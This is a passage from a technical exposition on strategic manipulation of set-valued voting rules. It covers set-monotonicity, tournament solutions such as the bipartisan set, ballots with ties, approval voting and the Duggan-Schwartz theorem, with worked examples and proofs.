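1. **From the sincere ballot to the intermediate one.** The winners are Y. A winner in the lower group has exactly the same candidates below her as before. If m is a winner, the candidates below m on B were the lower group, and they are all still below m. So the winning set stays Y.
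2. **From the false ballot to the intermediate one.** The winners are X, all in the upper group. The order within this group is the same as on B′, and the whole lower group is now below it. Nobody who was below a winner has moved above that winner, so the winning set stays X.

Both steps end in the same profile, which can have only one winning set. X and Y must therefore be equal, which contradicts the assumption that X weakly dominates Y.

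For example, suppose a voter's sincere ballot is abcde and the winners are {c, d}, but casting ebdca would change the winners to {a, c}. Her least preferred member of the new set is c, so the upper group is a, b and c. The false ballot ranks these three bca, so the intermediate ballot is bcade.

| Starting ballot | Swaps of neighbours | Who moves down | Winners throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | abcde → bacde → bcade | a | {c, d} |
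| False | ebdca → bedca → bdeca → bdcea → bdcae → bcdae → bcade | e, then d | {a, c} |

Only losing candidates move down in each row, so a set-monotonic rule would have to return both {c, d} and {a, c} for the ballot bcade. It can return only one set, so this lie cannot benefit the voter under any set-monotonic rule.

The proof relies on weak dominance being cautious. If Y could contain a candidate above m, rearranging the upper group might put another candidate above that winner, and step 1 would fail. This can happen under less cautious set extensions such as Fishburn's, so the theorem does not carry over to them.

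### Which rules are set-monotonic?

In Brandt's early version of the paper, two better-known properties, ordinary monotonicity for sets and the strong superset property, together imply set-monotonicity. The first requires that a winner who moves up on a ballot remain a winner. The second requires that the winning set stay the same if losing candidates withdraw.

Suppose a rule has both properties and a voter moves a losing candidate y down one place. Then y still loses, because otherwise moving y back up would turn a winner into a loser. Since y loses before and after the swap, removing y changes neither winning set. But without y the two profiles are identical, so the winning sets are the same.

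Plurality and Borda lack the strong superset property, because their winners in the nine-voter example lose to c if the other candidates withdraw.

Brandt lists six well-known rules that are set-monotonic for strict ballots: the omninomination rule, the Pareto rule, the Condorcet rule, the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. (The Condorcet rule returns everyone if there is no Condorcet winner.)

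The last two rules are easiest to define for an odd number of voters, because then no majority comparison can be tied. Generalizations of these rules allow such ties.

- **Minimal covering set.** A candidate x covers y if x beats y by majority and also beats everyone whom y beats. The minimal covering set is the smallest set with two properties. If only its members stand, none of them covers another, and if any one outsider joins them, some member covers the outsider. Dutta introduced this rule in 1988.
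- **Bipartisan set.** Imagine a game in which two players each name a candidate at the same time. The player whose candidate beats the other's by majority wins a point from the opponent, and naming the same candidate is a draw. There is exactly one lottery over the candidates that does at least as well on average as any strategy the opponent may use. The bipartisan set contains every candidate with a positive probability in this lottery.

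A related rule, the uncovered set, returns every candidate whom no other candidate covers. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) derives the minimal covering set from the uncovered set, and the bipartisan set from Copeland's rule, by finding the smallest sets that meet a stability condition. The bipartisan set cannot be manipulated, even though Copeland's rule can.

Three voters with the ballots ceadb, adbce and bcdea show how these rules differ. The majority results are:

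| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, d |
| b | c, e |
| c | a, d, e |
| d | b, e |
| e | a |

| Rule | Winners |
|---|---|
| Condorcet rule, top cycle | a, b, c, d, e |
| Pareto rule, uncovered set | a, b, c, d |
| Omninomination rule, minimal covering set, bipartisan set | a, b, c |

The uncovered set excludes e because c beats both e and a, the only candidate e beats. No candidate covers d when all five stand, but a covers d when only a, b, c and d stand, because a beats both d and b. The minimal covering set is therefore {a, b, c}. In the game, the best strategy is to name a, b and c with probability one third each, since d and e each beat only one of these three and lose to the other two.

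All three voters prefer c to e, yet the top cycle and the Condorcet rule still include e among the winners. The uncovered set never includes a candidate when every voter prefers some other candidate to it. If everyone prefers c to e, then c has at least as many supporters as e against every other candidate, so c covers e.

### The uncovered set and the coarsening argument

The uncovered set is not set-monotonic. Suppose the voter with the ballot bcdea moves the losing candidate e below a and casts bcdae. Then a beats e as well as b and d, so a covers d, and the uncovered set shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b, c}.

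The uncovered set, like the minimal covering set, is strategy-proof, because adding candidates to the ties of a strategy-proof rule preserves strategy-proofness as long as every sole winner still wins alone. The uncovered set always contains the minimal covering set, so we only need to check the sole winners. If the minimal covering set contains only x, then x covers each other candidate when only the two of them stand, which means x beats everyone. So x is the Condorcet winner, and the uncovered set also returns x alone.

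The same argument gives a broader result. Lederer (2020), in *Kelly-strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, arranges four of these rules in a chain: the bipartisan set is always contained in the minimal covering set, which is contained in the uncovered set, which is contained in the top cycle. All four return a single winner only if there is a Condorcet winner. If the bipartisan set is strategy-proof, so is every Condorcet extension that always includes its members.

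### Is there a condition that every strategy-proof rule must meet?

The uncovered set shows that a rule can be strategy-proof without being set-monotonic. Lederer gives another example, a modified omninomination rule that adds c to the winners if a and b share all the first places and every voter ranks c second. With the ballots acdb, acdb and bdca, the winners are {a, b}. If the third voter swaps the two losers c and d, the winners become {a, b, c}, which violates set-monotonicity. The modified rule is still strategy-proof by the coarsening argument, because it only adds a candidate to existing ties.

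For strict ballots, no natural necessary condition is known, and results since Brandt's paper seem to cover only particular rules or classes of rules. For example, Lederer's dissertation characterizes the top cycle using a mild form of strategy-proofness. Brandt's early paper proves a converse for rules that depend only on majority margins, but the proof works only if voters can report ties between candidates.

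Weakening set-monotonicity does not work well either. Set-monotonicity implies ordinary monotonicity and independence of losers, which means that changes in the order of losing candidates do not affect the outcome. Lederer shows that these two properties together are not enough for strategy-proofness, even under Nehring's all-strict comparison of sets. In the counterexample, only one voter's ballot matters. The rule returns {c, d} if she casts abcd and {a, b} if she casts cdab, so if her true ranking is abcd, she gains by casting cdab.

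### An answer to Barberà and Kelly

Barberà and Kelly left open whether reasonable strategy-proof rules exist once we give up rationalizability. For strict ballots, the Condorcet rule is one answer, but it does not narrow the choice at all when there is no Condorcet winner. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are better answers because they can narrow the choice even then. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set do so in the three-voter example. All four rules decide pairs by majority and have no nominator when there are three or more voters.

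The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set give up the rationalizability that Barberà and Kelly assumed, but they keep a weaker kind of consistency called stability. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) call a rule stable if it meets two conditions. Removing losers must not change the winning set, and if the same set wins from two agendas, it must also win when we combine them. The choices of a stable rule are not arbitrary, because a preference relation over sets of candidates, instead of over single candidates, can explain them all.

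### Can a group of voters manipulate these rules?

A group manipulates a rule if its members change their ballots together and the new winning set weakly dominates the old one according to each member's true ranking. Brandt points out that the proof for single voters extends easily to groups.

Suppose a group could change the outcome from Y to X in this way. We give each voter in the group her own intermediate ballot, using her least preferred alternative in X, and replace the group's ballots with these one at a time. The winning set stays Y at every step if we start from the sincere profile, and X if we start from the false one. Both paths end in the same profile, so X and Y must be equal.

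The coarsening argument also applies to groups, so the uncovered set resists group manipulation too. This holds for groups of any size, even if their members coordinate perfectly. But it only rules out manipulations in which every member gains under weak dominance. A group can still manipulate the rule if some members help the others in return for money, or accept a change that weak dominance does not rank.

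### Can voters gain by staying at home?

A voter can also sometimes get a better result by not voting, which is called the no-show paradox. In 1988, Moulin proved that every resolute Condorcet extension can lead to this paradox when there are at least four candidates and enough voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that 12 voters are enough. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, a computer search found a resolute Condorcet extension that avoids the paradox.

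Set-valued rules can avoid the paradox under weak dominance. According to Brandt, every strategy-proof Condorcet extension that depends only on majority margins does so, including the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set.

We can see why for rules that depend only on who wins or ties each majority comparison. Suppose a voter with ballot B would gain by abstaining. If we double the electorate by adding a copy of every voter, including her, every majority comparison keeps its result, so the winners are the same as when she votes.

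If one of the two voters with the ballot B reverses her ballot, the two ballots cancel out, and the result is the same as if both had abstained. Reversing her ballot therefore gets her the set she prefers, which is impossible if the rule is strategy-proof.

The proof at the start of this section works almost unchanged for the omninomination and Pareto rules. If a voter votes, her favourite t is among the winners, so abstaining could help her only by making t the sole winner. But then everyone else ranks t first, so t would also win alone if she voted.

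Avoiding the no-show paradox depends on comparing sets cautiously. For set-valued Condorcet extensions, *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* shows that the paradox returns with 17 voters if they are optimists and with 14 if they are pessimists. An optimist or a pessimist may prefer a new outcome that weak dominance cannot compare with the old one.

### How often do these rules return large sets?

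Of the rules that resist manipulation, the omninomination and Pareto rules are the least decisive. In a large electorate, almost every candidate is likely to be somebody's first choice, in which case both rules select almost all the candidates. Even a candidate whom all but one voter rank first can't win alone under either rule.

The Condorcet extensions do better, because they return a single winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner. How often one exists depends on the electorate. In a common theoretical benchmark, a fair coin toss decides each majority comparison. With m candidates, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then m/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is 50% for four candidates and about 2% for ten.

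Under this benchmark, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set each return all the candidates with probability approaching 1 as the number of candidates grows. The bipartisan set returns exactly half of the candidates on average, however many there are. With four candidates, it returns an average of 2 winners, compared with 2.375 for the top cycle.

Brandt and colleagues explain the figure of one half by reversing all of one candidate's majority results. The bipartisan set includes this candidate in exactly one of the two situations, before or after the reversal. Coin tosses make both equally likely, so each candidate has an even chance of being included. Any stable rule must include the candidate in at least one of them, so no stable rule can return fewer than half the candidates on average.

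These rules probably choose much smaller sets of winners in real elections than when coin tosses decide the majority comparisons. Brandt and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner is likely to exist in practice, and all the Condorcet extensions here then elect only that candidate. Large sets are mainly a problem when the majority comparisons form a cycle.

### Why set-monotonicity makes ties hard to break

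Set-monotonicity limits how much a rule can respond to new support. Suppose a and b are tied and c loses. If a thousand voters move a from just below c to just above c, set-monotonicity requires a and b to stay tied, even though a has gained support. As Lederer observes, a voter can never shrink the winning set by raising a winner past losing candidates. To break the tie, a voter has to change the order of a and b or move a loser above a winner.

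Set-monotonicity conflicts with positive responsiveness, which requires a tie to break when one of the tied winners gains support. Under Borda, a single point can break a tie, so a voter can remove a rival from the set of winners by ranking it lower.

A strategy-proof rule need not be set-monotonic, and giving up set-monotonicity can lead to smaller winning sets. In *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, Brandt and Geist (2016) looked for strategy-proof rules more selective than the bipartisan set. Even with five candidates, about 10¹⁸ rules depend only on majority comparisons and treat all candidates alike, so instead of checking each one, they used a program that solves logical constraints.

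For five candidates and an odd number of voters, they found exactly one such rule. It differs from the bipartisan set only when the majority comparisons have the following pattern, up to renaming the candidates: a, b and c form a cycle, all three beat d, d beats e, and e beats a, b and c. In that case, the bipartisan set returns all five candidates, but the new rule leaves out e.

We can check that this change is safe. With five candidates, a set of four is comparable only with sets of one or two, and neither rule ever returns exactly two winners. So we only need to consider moves between {a, b, c, d} and a sole winner x, who must be the Condorcet winner. In the pattern above, every candidate loses to at least one of a, b, c and d.

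- If a voter gained by moving from {a, b, c, d} to {x}, she would have to help x beat a rival among these four. But she already ranks x above that rival.
- If she gained by moving from {x} to {a, b, c, d}, she would have to help one of these four beat x. But she already ranks that candidate above x.

Brandt and Geist also found strategy-proof rules for larger numbers of candidates that return significantly smaller sets than the bipartisan set. However, the five-candidate rule violates composition-consistency, a condition that makes a rule resistant to adding near-identical candidates. They showed that, for up to five candidates, no strategy-proof rule that depends only on majority comparisons and meets this condition is more selective than the bipartisan set, but left open whether such a rule exists in general.

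## What changes when voters may rank candidates as tied?

Most of the positive results for strict ballots fail once voters may rank candidates as tied. No Condorcet extension remains strategy-proof under weak dominance, and the rules that remain strategy-proof tend to return many winners.

Voters often have ties in their preferences. Brandt and colleagues give the example of a voter who cares strongly about the environment and finds all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable. They also point out that a complete strict ranking of, say, 20 candidates is a heavy burden for voters. When the candidates are ways of assigning objects to people, someone who cares only about which object she gets is indifferent among all the assignments that give her the same one.

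Brackets show ties, so (ac)b is the ballot that ranks a and c joint first and b last. A tier is a group of candidates tied on a ballot, and a candidate tied with nobody forms a tier alone.

### More sets become comparable

Two comparable sets share at most one candidate when the ballot is strict, but a weak ballot lets them share any number, as long as all the shared candidates are in the same tier.

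This table counts the pairs of distinct sets for several ballots:

| Ballot | One set weakly dominates the other | All members of both sets tied | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| (ab)c | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| abcd | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| (ab)(cd) | 63 | 6 | 36 |
| (abc)d | 63 | 21 | 21 |

A ballot that ranks ten candidates in two tiers of five gives 60,543 pairs in which one set dominates the other, compared with 9,207 for a strict ballot. A ballot that ranks all candidates equally gives none, so more ties do not always mean more such pairs.

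With the new comparisons, two ways of making a rule strategy-proof no longer work. When there are five candidates and ballots are strict, a rule that always returns at least four candidates is automatically strategy-proof. But once ties are allowed, a voter with the ballot (abcd)e gains if the winners change from all five candidates to {a, b, c, d}. The coarsening argument, which lets us add candidates to the ties of a strategy-proof rule, also fails. Suppose the original rule returns {a, b} whether or not a voter with the ballot (ab)c lies. If the enlarged rule adds c only when she votes sincerely, she can now gain by lying.

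### Why every Condorcet extension fails

The top cycle is strategy-proof for strict ballots, but when ballots may contain ties, a single voter can manipulate it in an election with only three voters. Take the ballots (ac)b, abc and bca. Here a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie, so the top cycle returns all three. If the first voter casts acb instead, a beats both b and c by 2 to 1 and wins alone. She likes a and c equally and b less, so {a} weakly dominates {a, b, c}.

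Even if ballots could not contain ties, this voter would still benefit from knowing how the others vote. She would have to cast either acb or cab, and neither reverses a preference she holds. With the same two other ballots, cab leads to a three-way tie and acb elects a alone.

A different Condorcet extension might elect a alone in the first place, so this example does not cover them all. Brandt proves that with three or more candidates, none of them is strategy-proof when ballots may contain ties. For three candidates, the proof uses nine voters:

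| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (bc)a |
| 3 and 4 | (ac)b |
| 5 and 6 | (ab)c |
| 7 | cab |
| 8 | abc |
| 9 | bca |

In this profile, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 votes to 3 with two voters indifferent. The rule has to return at least one winner. Suppose b is among the winners, perhaps with others. Now let voters 3 and 4 move a above c, one after the other:

| Comparison | Original ballots | Voter 3 casts acb | Voters 3 and 4 cast acb |
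|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| a against c | 3–4 | 4–4 | 5–4 |
| b against c | 4–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 |

After both changes, a is the Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet extension returns {a}. Since b was a winner at the start, one of the two changes must remove b from the set of winners.

- **If b drops out when voter 3 changes her ballot**, voter 3 can manipulate the original profile. The new winners are a, c or both, all of whom she ranks first, while the old set contained her last choice.
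- **If b is still a winner after voter 3's change**, treat the ballots at that point as sincere. Voter 4 still has the ballot (ac)b and her last choice is among the winners. By casting acb, she makes a win alone.

The remaining profiles are those where the rule's original winners do not include b. If a is a winner, voters 1 and 2 can raise c in the same way, and if c is a winner, voters 5 and 6 can raise b. The proof works without assuming that the rule treats candidates or voters equally, because the profile contains a suitable pair of voters for every possible winner.

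Brandt's construction extends to m candidates with 3m voters. Brandt and colleagues later showed that four voters are enough for any m ≥ 3.

Every lie in this proof breaks one of the voter's true ties. However, Brandt notes that set-monotonicity still guarantees strategy-proofness if each voter's ties are fixed and she can misreport only the order of the tiers. In a matching market, for example, if everyone knows that a participant cares only about her own partner, she cannot pretend to prefer one of two matchings that give her the same partner.

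Weak dominance also has to count gains between overlapping sets, such as a move from {a, b, c} to {a} for a voter who prefers a to b and c. Nehring's all-strict sense of strategy-proofness does not count this move as a gain, because a is in both sets. Set-monotonicity still implies strategy-proofness in that sense when ballots allow ties.

### Three broader impossibility results

Brandt and colleagues extend the negative results to three large classes of rules, which together include almost every rule in the literature. Two of their theorems use the Pareto condition for ballots that allow ties. A candidate x Pareto-dominates y if every voter ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks x strictly higher. A Pareto-optimal rule never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate. The third theorem concerns the Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate in head-to-head majority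 comparisons.

| Class | Definition | Examples | What strategy-proofness implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based | The winners depend only on how often each candidate holds each position on a ballot | Plurality, Borda, omninomination rule | The rule is not Pareto-optimal (at least 4 candidates and 3 voters, or 5 candidates and 2 voters) |
| Support-based | The winners depend only on how many voters strictly prefer x to y, for every x and y | Borda, Pareto rule, top cycle | If the rule is Pareto-optimal, every voter is a nominator (at least 3 candidates) |
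| Non-imposing | Every candidate is the sole winner in some profile | Almost all common rules | The rule elects a Condorcet loser in some profile (at least 3 candidates and 4 voters) |

On a weak ballot, a candidate's position is the number of candidates ranked above her and the number tied with her. A nominator may have several favourites, and at least one of them is always among the winners.

#### A proof for rank-based rules

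For four candidates and three voters, a condensed version of the proof needs only two consequences of strategy-proofness:

- **Bottom tier:** if all the winners are in a voter's bottom tier, changing her ballot cannot bring in a winner from a higher tier. That would be a gain for her.
- **Top tier:** if all the current winners are in the top tier of a voter's new ballot, then after she casts it, all the winners are still in that tier. Otherwise, a voter who sincerely held the new ballot would gain by switching back to the old one.

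Suppose a rule is rank-based, Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof, and consider these three profiles:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Pareto-dominated by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (cd)(ab) | (ab)(cd) | a(bcd) | b |
| (bd)(ac) | (ac)(bd) | a(bcd) | c |
| (bc)(ad) | (ad)(bc) | a(bcd) | d |

Each candidate holds the same three positions in every profile, though on different voters' ballots. A rank-based rule must therefore return the same winners in all three. Since b, c and d each lose in one of them, a wins alone in all of them. We can now change the ballots step by step:

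1. In the first two profiles, let voters 2 and 3 switch to abcd. By the top-tier condition, a still wins alone.
2. Let voter 1 switch to (cd)ba in both. By the bottom-tier condition, only a and b can win if she switches from (cd)(ab), and only a and c can win if she switches from (bd)(ac). Both changes end in the same profile, so a wins alone there.
3. On the ballot (cd)ba, a is the only candidate in the bottom tier. So a also wins alone if voter 1 casts (bd)ca instead.
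4. If voter 1 casts (cd)ba and voter 2 switches to (ab)cd, only a and b can win. If voter 1 casts (bd)ca and voter 2 switches to (ac)bd, only a and c can win. The candidates' positions are the same in both profiles, so a wins alone in both.
5. Keep voter 2's ballot at (ab)cd and repeat steps 3 and 4 with voter 3 in place of voter 2. Then a wins alone when the ballots are (cd)ba, (ab)cd and (ab)cd.

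But in this last profile, b Pareto-dominates a, because voter 1 prefers b and the other two voters rank the two as tied. A Pareto-optimal rule cannot elect a there, so no such rule exists.

The theorem depends on which Pareto condition is used. The omninomination rule, which for weak ballots returns every candidate in some voter's top tier, is rank-based and still strategy-proof. With the ballots (ab)c and abc, it elects both a and b, although a Pareto-dominates b. It satisfies a weaker condition, which excludes a candidate only if all voters strictly prefer the same other candidate.

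#### What the other two theorems leave possible

The theorem on support-based rules shows that support-based rules that meet its conditions are indecisive. Even with a million voters, a candidate whom just one voter ranks alone in first place must be among the winners. The theorem is not an impossibility result, because the Pareto rule meets all its conditions.

The result becomes an impossibility if the rule may use only majority margins, meaning the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A Pareto-optimal rule elects a alone when the ballots are (ab)c, (ab)c and abc. The ballots bac, abc and abc produce the same margins, so a must win alone again. But the first voter's favourite is now b, so she is not a nominator, although the theorem would require her to be one.

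The third theorem means accepting one of two defects. The Pareto rule lets every candidate win alone in some profile but sometimes elects a Condorcet loser. With the ballots abc, bac and cab, for instance, c loses to both rivals but is still among the winners because it is the third voter's favourite. The rule that returns everyone except the Condorcet loser is also strategy-proof, but with three or more candidates it never returns a single winner.

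These theorems still allow a fair, strategy-proof rule to be more decisive than the Pareto rule. Brandt and colleagues describe one that treats all voters alike, is Pareto-optimal and has no nominators. It excludes Pareto-dominated candidates and some others. If all but one voter have candidate a among their favourites, the rule excludes any candidate b for whom at least two voters prefer a to b. A candidate who is the sole favourite of all but one voter therefore wins alone. How much more decisive such rules can be is an open question.

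### Why the Pareto rule survives

Feldman's result is that the Pareto rule stays strategy-proof for weak ballots. The proof uses two facts about Pareto dominance. First, dominance is transitive, so every dominated candidate is dominated by some undominated candidate. Second, any candidate who dominates a member of a voter's top tier is also in that tier, so every voter has at least one favourite among the winners.

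Suppose a voter's sincere ballot leads to the winners Y, and a lie leads to a set X that weakly dominates Y. Since Y contains one of her favourites, every member of X must be a favourite too. Y must also contain some y whom she likes less, or X would not be an improvement.

After the lie, y no longer wins, so some member x of X Pareto-dominates y. The other voters, whose ballots have not changed, therefore all rank x at least as high as y. The voter herself sincerely ranks x above y. So x already Pareto-dominated y when she was sincere, and y could not have been in Y.

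A voter who wants to replace y with one of her favourites can do no more than rank them sincerely. Under a Condorcet extension, however, she may also have to break a tie between two favourites so that one of them can beat the other's supporters.

### Approval ballots

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidates with the most approvals win. An approval ballot is a weak ranking with at most two tiers. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, call a voter's preferences dichotomous if they divide the candidates into two groups and she is indifferent within each.

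For such a voter, a winning set can contain only candidates she likes, only candidates she dislikes, or a mix of both. Weak dominance ranks any set of only liked candidates above any mixed set, and any mixed set above any set of only disliked candidates. Two mixed sets are not comparable, because each contains a disliked candidate who is worse than a liked candidate in the other. Two sets of only liked candidates are equally good, as are two sets of only disliked candidates.

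#### Why approval voting is strategy-proof for two tiers

Consider a voter with dichotomous preferences and count only the approvals from everyone else. Let p be the highest total for a candidate she likes, and q the highest total for a candidate she dislikes. If she approves exactly the candidates she likes, the highest totals become p + 1 and q:

| Totals from the other voters | Winners if she is sincere |
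|---|---|
| p + 1 > q | Only liked candidates |
| p + 1 = q | Both liked and disliked candidates |
| p + 1 < q | Only disliked candidates |

No other ballot can raise the best total among the liked candidates above p + 1 or lower the best total among the disliked ones below q. If any ballot produces only liked winners, then p + 1 > q, so her sincere ballot does too. If any ballot produces at least one liked winner, then p + 1 ≥ q, so her sincere ballot does too. She therefore can't get a better kind of set by lying, so approval voting is strategy-proof under weak dominance when all voters have dichotomous preferences.

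The same totals show that if her sincere ballot and a lie both lead to mixed sets, the lie can only remove liked candidates from the tie, by withholding approval, or add disliked ones, by approving them. So she would not gain even if she compared mixed sets less cautiously.

Brams and Fishburn prove a result of this kind with a different definition of strategy-proofness. They call a voting system strategy-proof for a voter if she has exactly one undominated ballot, in the game-theoretic sense of dominance. Under approval voting, a voter with dichotomous preferences has one such ballot, on which she approves exactly the candidates she likes. Brams and Fishburn also make assumptions about tied outcomes that allow more pairs of sets to be compared than weak dominance does. For example, they assume that a voter with the ranking abc finds {a, b} at least as good as {a, b, c}.

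They compare approval voting with other systems in which voters do not rank candidates and may vote only for certain numbers of them. Approval voting is the only one that is strategy-proof in their sense for all dichotomous preferences. Under plurality, a voter who likes two candidates equally has to guess which one is more likely to win. In the 1970 Senate race in New York, the conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote. His two opponents, both more liberal, received 37% and 24%. Approval voting would have let a liberal voter vote for both of them.

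Vorsatz's *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* shows that approval voting is the only rule on this domain that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, is strategy-proof, and satisfies a strict form of monotonicity.

#### Why this does not contradict the impossibility results

*An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) points out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to approval ballots because it assumes strict rankings. Some extensions of the theorem to weak rankings do not apply to these ballots either.

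The comparison with the nine-voter proof is more surprising, because approval voting is a Condorcet extension when all preferences are dichotomous. A voter who prefers x to y approves x and not y, and a voter who is indifferent approves both or neither. So x beats y by majority exactly when x has more approvals, and majority cycles are impossible. The nine-voter proof does not apply here because it relies on ballots with three tiers, both to form the majority cycle and for the voters' lies.

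#### What happens with three or more tiers

The guarantee disappears if a voter distinguishes three levels of candidates. Suppose her true ranking is abc. Approving only a and approving both a and b are both reasonable ways to express it, but which is better depends on the other voters:

| Approvals from the other voters | If she approves only a | If she approves a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a: 5, b: 5, c: 3 | a wins | a and b tie |
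| a: 3, b: 5, c: 5 | b and c tie | b wins |

In the first case {a} weakly dominates {a, b}, and in the second {b} weakly dominates {b, c}. So whichever of the two ballots we call sincere, the voter can sometimes gain by casting the other. Brams and Fishburn show that no system of the kind they study is strategy-proof, in their sense, for a voter who ranks the candidates in three or more tiers.

With four tiers, a voter's best ballot may even skip a candidate and approve one she ranks lower. In an example from Brams and Fishburn, a voter has the ranking abcd, and all the others have the preferences (ab)(cd) or (cd)(ab). Their votes give a and b equal totals, and likewise c and d. If she expects one pair to lead the other by at least two votes but does not know which, she should approve a and c. Then a wins alone if a and b are ahead, and c wins alone if c and d are ahead. Approving a, b and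 c would leave a tied with b in the first case, and approving only a would leave c tied with d in the second.

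## What happens when voters are assumed to compare more pairs of sets?

If voters rank more pairs of sets than weak dominance does, more lies count as manipulations and fewer rules are strategy-proof. How many rules remain strategy-proof depends on which comparisons we add. We assume strict ballots until the part on ties.

### Four bolder ways to compare sets

To compare two different sets X and Y, we can sort their members into candidates only in X, candidates only in Y, and shared candidates.

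- **Fishburn's extension** ranks X above Y if the voter ranks everyone only in X above everyone in Y, and everyone in X above everyone only in Y. (An empty group imposes no condition.) It suits a voter who knows that a chair with a fixed strict ranking will break the tie, but does not know the ranking. Brandt and Lederer give a second motivation, in which each candidate has a fixed weight, unknown to the voter, and a lottery gives the tied candidates chances in proportion to their weights.
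- **Gärdenfors's extension** agrees with Fishburn's if one set contains the other. Otherwise, it ranks X above Y if the voter ranks everyone only in X above everyone only in Y, wherever the shared candidates stand. It suits a voter who expects each shared candidate to be equally likely to win from either set.
- **The optimist's ordering** compares only the best members, because the optimist expects every tie-break to go her way.
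- **The pessimist's ordering** compares only the worst members, because the pessimist expects every tie-break to go against her.

The names can mislead. As Brandt and Geist point out, some authors call Fishburn's extension the Gärdenfors extension.

For a voter with the ballot abc, three pairs of sets are enough to tell all these orderings apart. The table gives the better set in each pair:

| | {a, b} or {a, b, c} | {a, c} or {b, c} | {a, c} or {b} |
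|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Fishburn | {a, b} | unranked | unranked |
| Gärdenfors | {a, b} | {a, c} | unranked |
| Optimist | equally good | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Pessimist | {a, b} | equally good | {b} |

Fishburn's extension does not rank {a, c} against {b, c} because the chair's ranking might be bca, and the chair would then pick c from the first set but b from the second. Gärdenfors's extension ranks them by comparing a with b, since c is in both sets.

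### Which orderings contain which?

Fishburn's extension includes every comparison that weak dominance makes. If X weakly dominates Y, the two sets share at most one candidate, who is the worst member of X and the best member of Y. Every candidate who is only in X is therefore above everyone in Y, and everyone in X is above every candidate who is only in Y. Gärdenfors's extension drops some of Fishburn's conditions, so it includes all of Fishburn's comparisons.

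We can count how many pairs of distinct sets each ordering ranks strictly:

| Candidates | All pairs | Weak dominance | Fishburn | Gärdenfors | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 105 | 45 | 58 | 77 | 70 |
| 5 | 465 | 124 | 178 | 292 | 310 |
| 10 | 522,753 | 9,207 | 19,714 | 146,999 | 348,502 |

The pessimist's numbers are the same as the optimist's. Both treat the remaining pairs as equally good, so their orderings are complete. With ten candidates, Fishburn's extension still leaves 96% of the pairs unranked.

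The optimist and the pessimist do not fit into the chain, since each is indifferent between some sets that weak dominance ranks. But any gain under Fishburn's extension, like any gain under weak dominance, is a gain for at least one of them. Suppose a voter prefers X to Y under Fishburn's extension. If some candidates are only in X, she ranks them above everyone in Y, so the optimist gains. Otherwise Y consists of X and some extra candidates, whom she ranks below everyone in X, so the pessimist gains.

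The converse fails. If the ballot is abc, the optimist gains when the outcome changes from {b} to {a, c} and the pessimist gains from the reverse change, but neither weak dominance nor Fishburn's extension ranks these sets. The result also does not extend to Gärdenfors's ordering, which ranks {a, b, d} above {a, c, d} for the ballot abcd. These sets have the same best and worst members, so the optimist and the pessimist are both indifferent between them.

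A rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate is therefore strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension too.

The choice of ordering can also determine whether uncertainty about the voting rule prevents manipulation. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, consider a voter who knows the other ballots but not which of several rules will count them. She lies only if the lie helps under all of them. Suppose the possible rules are Borda and Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidates with the lowest Borda score. With three candidates and at least four voters, no lie improves the result by weak dominance under both rules, although each rule alone can be manipulated.

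The safeguard does not stop optimists from manipulating. With the ballots abc, abc, bac, cba and cba, both rules elect b. If the first voter casts acb instead, all three candidates have 5 Borda points and both rules return {a, b, c}. If the first voter is an optimist, they prefer this result because their favorite, a, might now win.

### The Duggan-Schwartz theorem

If we count the gains of both optimists and pessimists, we get a result much like the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but for rules with ties:

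Suppose there are at least three candidates, and every candidate wins alone in at least one profile. If no optimist or pessimist can manipulate the rule, then some voter is a nominator, meaning her first choice is always among the winners.

The theorem comes from Duggan and Schwartz's *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (2000). Their main version starts from the weaker conditions that each candidate is among the winners in at least one profile and that no voter is a dictator, someone whose first choice always wins alone. In return, it restricts ties. If all voters cast the same ballot, with x first and y second, there must be only one winner, and this must still hold if one voter swaps x and y.

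Duggan and Schwartz wanted to allow voters to disagree about how a tie will end. When the House of Representatives settled the presidential election of 1824, for example, the outcome surprised some voters more than others. Duggan and Schwartz count a lie as a manipulation if, whatever chances the voter gives the tied candidates, some utility function that fits her ballot makes the new outcome better. A lie meets this definition exactly when an optimist or a pessimist would gain from it.

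If every utility function had to make the new outcome better, the definition would amount to weak dominance, and the theorem would fail. Duggan and Schwartz's counterexample is the Condorcet rule, which returns all the candidates if there is no Condorcet winner. With three voters and three candidates, this rule would meet all their conditions.

Optimists and pessimists can both manipulate that rule. With the ballots abc, bac and cba, b is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter casts acb instead, the majority comparisons form a cycle and all three candidates win. An optimist prefers this outcome because a is now among the winners. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, all three candidates win. If the first voter casts bac instead, b wins alone, which a pessimist prefers because c no longer wins.

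### A proof of the theorem

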